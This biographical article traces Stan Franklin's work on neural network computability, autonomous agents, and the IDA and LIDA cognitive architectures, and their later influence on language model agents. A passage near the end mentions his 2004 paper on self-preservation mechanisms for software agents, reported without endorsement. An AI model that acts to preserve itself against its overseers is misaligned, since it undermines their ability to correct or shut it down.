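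Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, soon showed that a finite network can also simulate any Turing machine, if its cells can hold fractions of unlimited precision. They stored the machine's memory in the base-4 digits of such fractions, and 1,058 cells were enough to simulate a universal machine, which can run any program. Franklin and Garzon had instead needed unlimited cells, each with only a few possible values. A physical network has neither unlimited cells nor unlimited precision, so both results concern what is possible in principle. They don't establish whether a network could learn these computations.

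A neural network running without outside help needs a way to signal that it has finished. Franklin and Garzon (1992), in *On stability and solvability*, argued that a network solves a problem by settling into a stable state. They also showed that no neural network can determine, for every network, whether that network will settle. This is the counterpart of Turing's proof, known as the halting problem, that no program can tell in every case whether another program will stop. The same year, Garzon, Franklin and colleagues (1992), in *Design and testing of a general-purpose neurocomputer*, used only software simulations to test a design for a machine that could run any such network.

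David Chalmers recalled that Franklin's work on neural networks implementing Turing machines influenced his own thinking about how networks could represent structured information. In 1991 Franklin invited Chalmers to Memphis to give his first departmental talk, apparently without realising that he was still a graduate student.

Franklin also developed a neural network to help diagnose appendicitis, working with his student David Kilman and the physician Dan Jones. According to Jones, a company sold the program to doctors for several years. Jones gave no figures for its accuracy.

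### The Institute for Intelligent Systems

In 1985 the psychologist Art Graesser came to Memphis for a job interview. He wanted to combine psychology with artificial intelligence, so his hosts arranged an hour with Franklin. The two talked about the human mind and recent computer models of it, and Graesser took the job over a better-paid one at IBM.

Over the next few years they gathered a community of about 40 researchers and onlookers. About a dozen had lunch together every Wednesday at a Chinese restaurant near campus, where they mostly argued about intelligent systems. A weekly seminar on cognitive science, the interdisciplinary study of the mind, also began in these years and was still running when Franklin died.

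Franklin was a demanding audience member. He interrupted Andrew Olney, then a master's student, on the first slide of a talk to ask what "reduced" meant in his description of a grammar as a "reduced representation". Graesser remembered that Franklin's interruptions irritated some people but relieved others who were just as confused.

Franklin, Graesser and the philosopher Terry Horgan came up with the plan for a formal institute while jogging through a Memphis park. They wanted a centre for the study of intelligence in people, animals and computers. Sources give different founding dates for the Institute for Intelligent Systems, probably because they refer to different stages. The institute itself uses 1985, the year Graesser and Franklin met. In his summary of Franklin's career, Graesser writes that they founded it in 1987. The Tennessee Board of Regents recognised it in 1988.

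The IIS later brought in a large part of the university's outside research money. Graesser was responsible for much of it, and The University of Memphis Magazine credits his projects with more than $30 million. Andy Meyers, the vice provost for research, called Graesser the driving force behind large-scale science at Memphis, but also credited Franklin and the rest of the IIS team with making the university more interdisciplinary. Graesser called Franklin the heart of the institute's creation.

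### *Artificial Minds*

Franklin's reading and discussions in these years led to *Artificial Minds*, which MIT Press published in 1995. The book surveys research on how minds work. In it, Franklin proposed that a mind is the control structure of an autonomous agent, a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of its own agenda. In his view, the mind's main job is to decide what to do next, and perception, memory and reasoning matter because they help with that decision.

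On this view mind is a matter of degree, so animals and some machines can have simple minds. Franklin also expected a mind to consist of many different mechanisms working fairly independently, with no single principle behind them all. The approach lets researchers compare very different systems by how each one selects its actions. It applies less easily to thinking that leads to no action, such as proving a theorem for its own sake.

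The book follows three debates: whether computers can think, whether intelligence requires rules and symbols or can come from neural networks, and whether a mind needs internal representations of the world. The systems it covers include Allen Newell's Soar, which solves problems by applying rules, and Rodney Brooks's robots, which react to their surroundings without a central model of them. It also covers Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as a society of simple agents and Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, which spreads each memory over many storage locations.

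Franklin also discussed a little-known idea that John Jackson had published in a newsletter in 1987. Jackson imagined the mind as a stadium full of "demons", each able to do one small thing. The few on the playing field act, while those in the stands shout louder the more events on the field excite them. The loudest joins those on the field. Demons that are on the field together form stronger links, which makes them more likely to call one another up later. After reading the paper, Franklin wrote to Jackson and asked about his research team. This amused Jackson, who described himself as an apparent nonentity.

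Journals in physics, artificial intelligence and consciousness studies reviewed the book between 1997 and 1999. Luciano da Fontoura Costa called his review in *Psyche* "Franklin's New Infant Theory of Mind". The title implies that the book is more than a survey but that its theory is still undeveloped.

Later praise came mostly from people who knew Franklin. Chalmers called the book a classic, and Antonio Lieto, who works on artificial intelligence and cognitive science, described it as a map of research directions that others had not yet explored. Jackson valued its openness to many approaches at a time when most authors examined one favoured view in detail.

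Graesser thought the book was 20 years ahead of its time because it contrasted older, rule-based artificial intelligence with neural networks, genetic algorithms, fuzzy control and societies of agents. He was right about neural networks, which came to dominate the field in the 2010s. Genetic algorithms and fuzzy control did not. Franklin had expected systems to combine many separate mechanisms, but the most successful ones have relied much more on training large networks.

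## The research group and its models of mind

The theory in *Artificial Minds* rested on the idea of an autonomous agent, and colleagues kept asking Franklin how such agents differed from ordinary programs. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions then in use. One of them, read loosely, covered every program that takes input and produces output. Their own definition has six conditions:

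1. An agent exists within an environment and forms part of it. A robot whose only sensors are cameras is therefore not an agent in a dark room.
2. It senses that environment, and nobody has to feed it input.
3. It acts on the environment, and nobody has to interpret its output.
4. It does this over a period of time.
5. It pursues its own agenda, which may come from evolution or from a designer.
6. Its actions can affect what it senses later.

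A thermostat qualifies as an autonomous agent. For as long as it has power, it senses the temperature and switches the heating on and off to meet a goal that its designer built in, and the heating changes the temperature it senses next. A payroll program does not qualify, because it runs once and stops until someone calls it again, and the payslips it prints do not normally affect its later input. An ordinary spell checker does not qualify for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as the user types might.

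Franklin and Graesser conceded that their definition of an agent was too broad to be useful as it stood, since it covered people, bacteria and thermostats. Their remedy came from topology, where mathematicians define a general kind of space and then study subclasses with extra properties. Researchers could likewise add mobility, learning or communication to the basic definition. But the definition does not specify which properties matter most, and Franklin and Graesser suggested several competing ways to classify agents. Its breadth probably helps explain the paper's thousands of citations, since researchers could adopt the definition and add whatever restrictions they needed.

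### From seminar announcements to IDA

When Myles Bogner came to Memphis as a graduate student in the mid-1990s, Franklin's new team was called the "Conscious" Software Research Group, and it still used that name in 2001. By 2006, when Vivek Datla joined, it had become the Cognitive Computing Research Group (CCRG). Its meetings became less frequent after Franklin retired, and the last was in early 2019.

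One of the group's early programs, Sumpy, maintained files on a Unix computer. Separate parts moved through the directories, compressed files, made backups and put the program to sleep when the machine was busy. Another program, Virtual Mattie (VMattie), collected seminar details from organisers by email, then wrote and sent out the weekly announcement.

Conscious Mattie, or CMattie, did the same clerical job with a global workspace added. In *Artificial Minds*, Franklin had discussed John Jackson's image of the mind as a stadium full of demons. Jackson recalled in the tributes collected by Graesser and colleagues that Jeff Whitledge, a member of the group, was the first to implement Baars's theory on a computer. Franklin told him that they had used Jackson's 1987 paper as the specification.

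In *An Agent Architecture Potentially Capable of Robust Autonomy* (2001), Franklin justified adding consciousness to a program that announces seminars. In Baars's theory, consciousness helps people deal with new and unexpected situations, and a program that has to work without supervision needs some way to do the same.

The Navy gave the group a much harder job. Sailors need a new post at the end of each tour, and the Navy employed some 280 people, called detailers, to arrange these moves. A detailer had to fill the Navy's vacancies, follow about sixty policies and keep moving costs down, while giving sailors what they wanted where possible. IDA was meant to automate this work for one community, the aircraft technicians. Navy agencies put about $1.5 million into the project.

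### One sailor's email

In *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work* (2003), Franklin described how IDA handled a request. Suppose a technician writes to ask for a new post and mentions that she would like to live on the West Coast. IDA looks for telltale features in her message without analysing the grammar in full, which was feasible because the messages fell into only a few dozen types with fairly predictable contents. Codelets, small programs that each have one narrow job, carry out this work. Some pick out her name, pay grade and social security number and fit these into a template.

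IDA uses her name and number to retrieve her personnel record. It then searches the Navy's vacancies, rules out those that break a fixed requirement, and gives each remaining job a score:

fitness = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(sailor, job)

Each function fₖ measures how suitable the job is in one respect, such as moving costs or the policy on alternating sea and shore duty. The weight wₖ reflects how important that respect is.

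IDA checks the timing of each job, starting with the one that scored highest. It picks a date for the technician to depart from her current post, then adds time for leave, travel and any training to calculate when she would arrive. The gap is the number of months by which her arrival would miss the job's arrival window. If the window closes in August and she would arrive in October, the gap is two. When the gap is too large, IDA tries other departure dates, and after several failures it may drop the job.

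IDA decides which job to offer by following William James's account of voluntary action, which Baars had built into his theory. James thought that people act on any idea that comes to mind unless another idea opposes it. In IDA, a codelet proposes a job by winning the competition for attention. Other codelets, which give different weights to cost, priority and timing, can object or propose another job. If none does so within a time limit, a timekeeper codelet marks the job as one to offer.

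Two codelets could keep proposing rival jobs forever, so the group made each repeated proposal weaker and therefore less likely to win attention again. The group also had the timekeeper shorten the time limit as the process went on.

IDA then emails the offer. The technician can accept it, ask for a particular job or base, or ask to wait for the next list of vacancies. A negotiation might take half a dozen messages. If it failed, IDA would assign her a job anyway, although the Navy wanted this to happen as rarely as possible.

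### How the group tested IDA

In 2003 Franklin could not yet report any exchanges between IDA and real sailors looking for a post. Two years into the five-year project, the Navy had decided it wanted a different system, with a separate agent for each command and each of more than 300,000 sailors. The group finished IDA as a basis for that system and tested it with human detailers, who played the part of sailors.

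Franklin reported that IDA could do everything a detailer did except write the final orders. He did not say how many test sessions there were, or how often IDA chose the job a detailer would have chosen. Kelemen, Franklin and Liang studied the scoring of jobs in more detail in *Learning High Quality Decisions with Neural Networks in "Conscious" Software Agents* (2005) and proposed a neural network to help with it.

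Jackson remembered that the group's software had discussed new assignments with Navy sailors by email and convinced them they were talking to a human. Franklin's account makes this very unlikely. Jackson may have been thinking of the sessions with detailers, or of later descriptions that made IDA sound as if it were in use. *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* (2005), which Franklin wrote with Baars and two others, described IDA as performing a real personnel task for the Navy. An article on *Understanding Consciousness & The Brain* went further and described it as negotiating with sailors.

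Franklin thought that the same technology, with enough added knowledge, could do the work of travel agents, loan officers and many others who work with clients and databases. This was optimistic, because programmers would have had to build in the messages, policies and databases of each occupation. The group later proposed versions for hospital triage and medical diagnosis.

### From IDA to LIDA

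Baars's theory supplied the overall design of IDA but not the algorithms, most of which Franklin's group took from existing work in artificial intelligence. Perception used methods from Copycat, an analogy-making program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell. Memory used Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, and the competition for attention used Jackson's demons. To choose actions, IDA used Pattie Maes's behaviour nets, in which possible actions pass activation, a numerical measure of strength, to one another. The strongest action runs if its preconditions hold and its activation is above a threshold.

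To turn Baars's theory into software, the group had to settle questions that a verbal account can leave open, such as what happens when two proposals keep alternating. The theory did not dictate the answers, and other algorithms could have fitted it equally well, so IDA's success or failure was only weak evidence about the theory.

IDA's successor, LIDA, added three kinds of learning. *MIRA* (2019), a design for a film recommender that draws on LIDA, lists them as perceptual (recognising things), episodic (remembering events) and procedural (acquiring skills). LIDA originally stood for "Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent", but by 2022 the group had replaced "Distribution" with "Decision", which suited a general model of mind better.

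LIDA works in repeated cycles. A driver approaching a car that has begun to brake might go through one like this:

1. **Perceive.** Detectors for simple features, such as patches of red light, activate stored knowledge of objects and events. The driver recognises a braking car. This goes into a workspace, where it calls up related memories and becomes part of a model of the current situation.
2. **Compete for attention.** Attention codelets pick out parts of that model and form coalitions around them. One coalition might carry the braking car and another the song on the radio. The coalition with the highest activation wins.
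3. **Broadcast.** The winning content, here the braking car, goes out to every memory system and to the processes that select actions. In the model, this is the moment at which the driver becomes conscious of it.
4. **Choose an action.** Procedural memory offers actions that suit the broadcast, such as braking or changing lanes. LIDA selects one and works out the movements.
5. **Learn.** While this is happening, the memory systems use the broadcast to store new information or strengthen what they already hold.

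*The Role of Consciousness in Memory* put the rate at five to ten cycles a second, and later accounts usually give about ten. Longer thinking, such as choosing a sailor's next post, takes many cycles.

### Complexity and evidence

Even admirers found LIDA hard to learn. Jackson felt a duty to explain it to others, but after repeated attempts he still could not remember its structure. He thought this difficulty was why LIDA was less well known than simpler systems. The ethicist Wendell Wallach learned it from Franklin in person over several days, which he described as gruelling at times but eventually exhilarating.

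The Cognitive Computing Research Group responded with teaching material. Its *Papers*, a list of publications up to 2023, includes a tutorial and a general software framework from 2011, and a second tutorial from 2016 that has nine authors and is 26 pages long.

A more serious criticism is that the group specified much of the model before building or testing it. *MIRA* describes LIDA as conceptual and only partly computational, and Franklin acknowledged in 2003 that a few of IDA's modules had been designed but not built. He replied in the 2005 paper that the model was a working agent whose design produced hypotheses about human minds, and that it was not meant to predict numerical results from experiments. The hypotheses were all testable in principle, and Franklin expected better neuroscience methods to make direct tests possible.

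This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it leaves the hypotheses with little support, because a program can do a detailer's job in ways that no human mind uses. The group seems to have felt the need for closer contact with experiments. In 2012 Tamas Madl and Franklin published a LIDA-based model of the attentional blink, people's tendency to miss a second target that appears shortly after a first. The next year the group set out LIDA's main assumptions in a journal article. Other researchers published commentaries, and Strain and Franklin wrote a reply.

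Franklin also took part in animal research, co-authoring a 2008 study which concluded that meadow voles can recall the what, where and when of a single past event. This work fitted his belief that minds come in degrees and that one general model might cover many species.

### Was LIDA conscious?

Franklin usually put "conscious" in quotation marks when he wrote about his software. He explained in *"Conscious" Software Agents* that IDA was "conscious" in the sense of implementing Baars's theory. This is functional consciousness, which concerns what consciousness does for an agent. A program could have it without having phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience, such as what it is like to see red or be in pain.

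Franklin was interested in both. The subtitle of that talk asked whether such agents could be, or already were, sentient, and he called a 2003 article "IDA: A Conscious Artifact?". In 2009 he and Baars published "Consciousness is computational". If that is true, a machine running the right computations would be conscious, so people asked whether LIDA was. David Chalmers recalled that Franklin, like almost everyone else, said it was not.

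The two positions are compatible if LIDA lacked some of the necessary computations. Another of Franklin's 2009 papers proposed perceptual stability and a self as guides to machine consciousness, which suggests that he was looking for what else a machine would need. But adding more mechanisms would not persuade anyone who doubts that computation can produce experience.

### Moral decisions and general intelligence

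In 2007 Franklin visited Wallach for a meeting of a technology and ethics group at Yale and taught him about LIDA over several days. Wallach wanted a single model of how people and computers could make moral decisions. He, Franklin and the philosopher Colin Allen wrote a chapter on the subject for Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2008), followed by papers in 2010 and 2011. LIDA suited this work because IDA already let one process object to another's proposal, and those objections could be moral as well as financial. Franklin returned to the subject with Madl in 2015.

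During the same period he helped organise research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with abilities as broad as a person's. Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang held a small workshop in 2006, where Franklin presented LIDA and the participants discussed starting a regular conference. Franklin arranged for the University of Memphis to host the first conference in 2008 and chaired it, while Goertzel and Wang ran the programme. Goertzel thought that holding it at a university gave academic legitimacy to what was then a marginal subject. The conference became annual.

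Franklin apparently left no published statement on whether advanced AI could endanger humanity. No title in the group's list of papers addresses the question, and none of the colleagues who wrote tributes mentioned his opinion. He may have discussed it in a talk or interview. The closest remarks in his papers are practical. In 1996 he and Graesser noted that users might be unable to call back agents that move around the internet, and in 2003 he wrote that nobody would want IDA to send a customer an angry message. In 2004 he and Uma Ramamurthy published a paper on self-preservation mechanisms for software agents, a feature many AI risk researchers now consider dangerous.

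### LIDA and language models

The Cognitive Computing Research Group's list of papers ends in 2023, the year of Franklin's death. Its last entries include two papers by his former student Daqi Dong on agents that can describe their own conscious contents, and one by Alexander Hölken, Sean Kugele, Albert Newen and Franklin on modelling the self in LIDA. Other researchers still use LIDA. *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) uses it as one basis for describing how people carry out skilled work, because it covers both attention and automatic behaviour.

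Most of the recent interest comes from developers of language model agents, which are language models connected to tools and memory to carry out tasks. Chalmers thought that multimodal language models built around a global workspace were recognisably descended from Franklin's work. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which several processes monitor the system in parallel and compete, and the winning signal goes out to the rest. The paper traces this pattern to CMattie and LIDA but uses it purely as engineering and makes no claim about minds.

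The same paper lists several pieces of more closely related work. Romero and colleagues proposed a language model agent inspired by LIDA. CogniPair (2025) uses a neural version of the workspace theory to simulate speed dating and hiring, and the Unified Mind Model (2025) bases the overall design of autonomous agents on the theory.

Some designs may borrow little more than the name "workspace". *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) points out that a message bus only carries messages between components. A workspace like LIDA's must also have limited capacity, make contents compete for it, select a winner and make that winner widely available. The system must then learn from what entered the workspace. Language models that post to a shared message board would not meet these requirements.

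The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes in *AI and Consciousness* (2025) that AI architectures are beginning to resemble those that many scientists associate with consciousness, but that experts do not know whether such systems would have experiences. It can be hard even to tell whether a system has such an architecture. Franklin's programmers wrote the workspace into LIDA, but any workspace in a trained language model would have developed during training, so researchers have to look for it. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026), which cites LIDA, proposes a method that uses cause and effect inside a language model to check whether it computes through a workspace.
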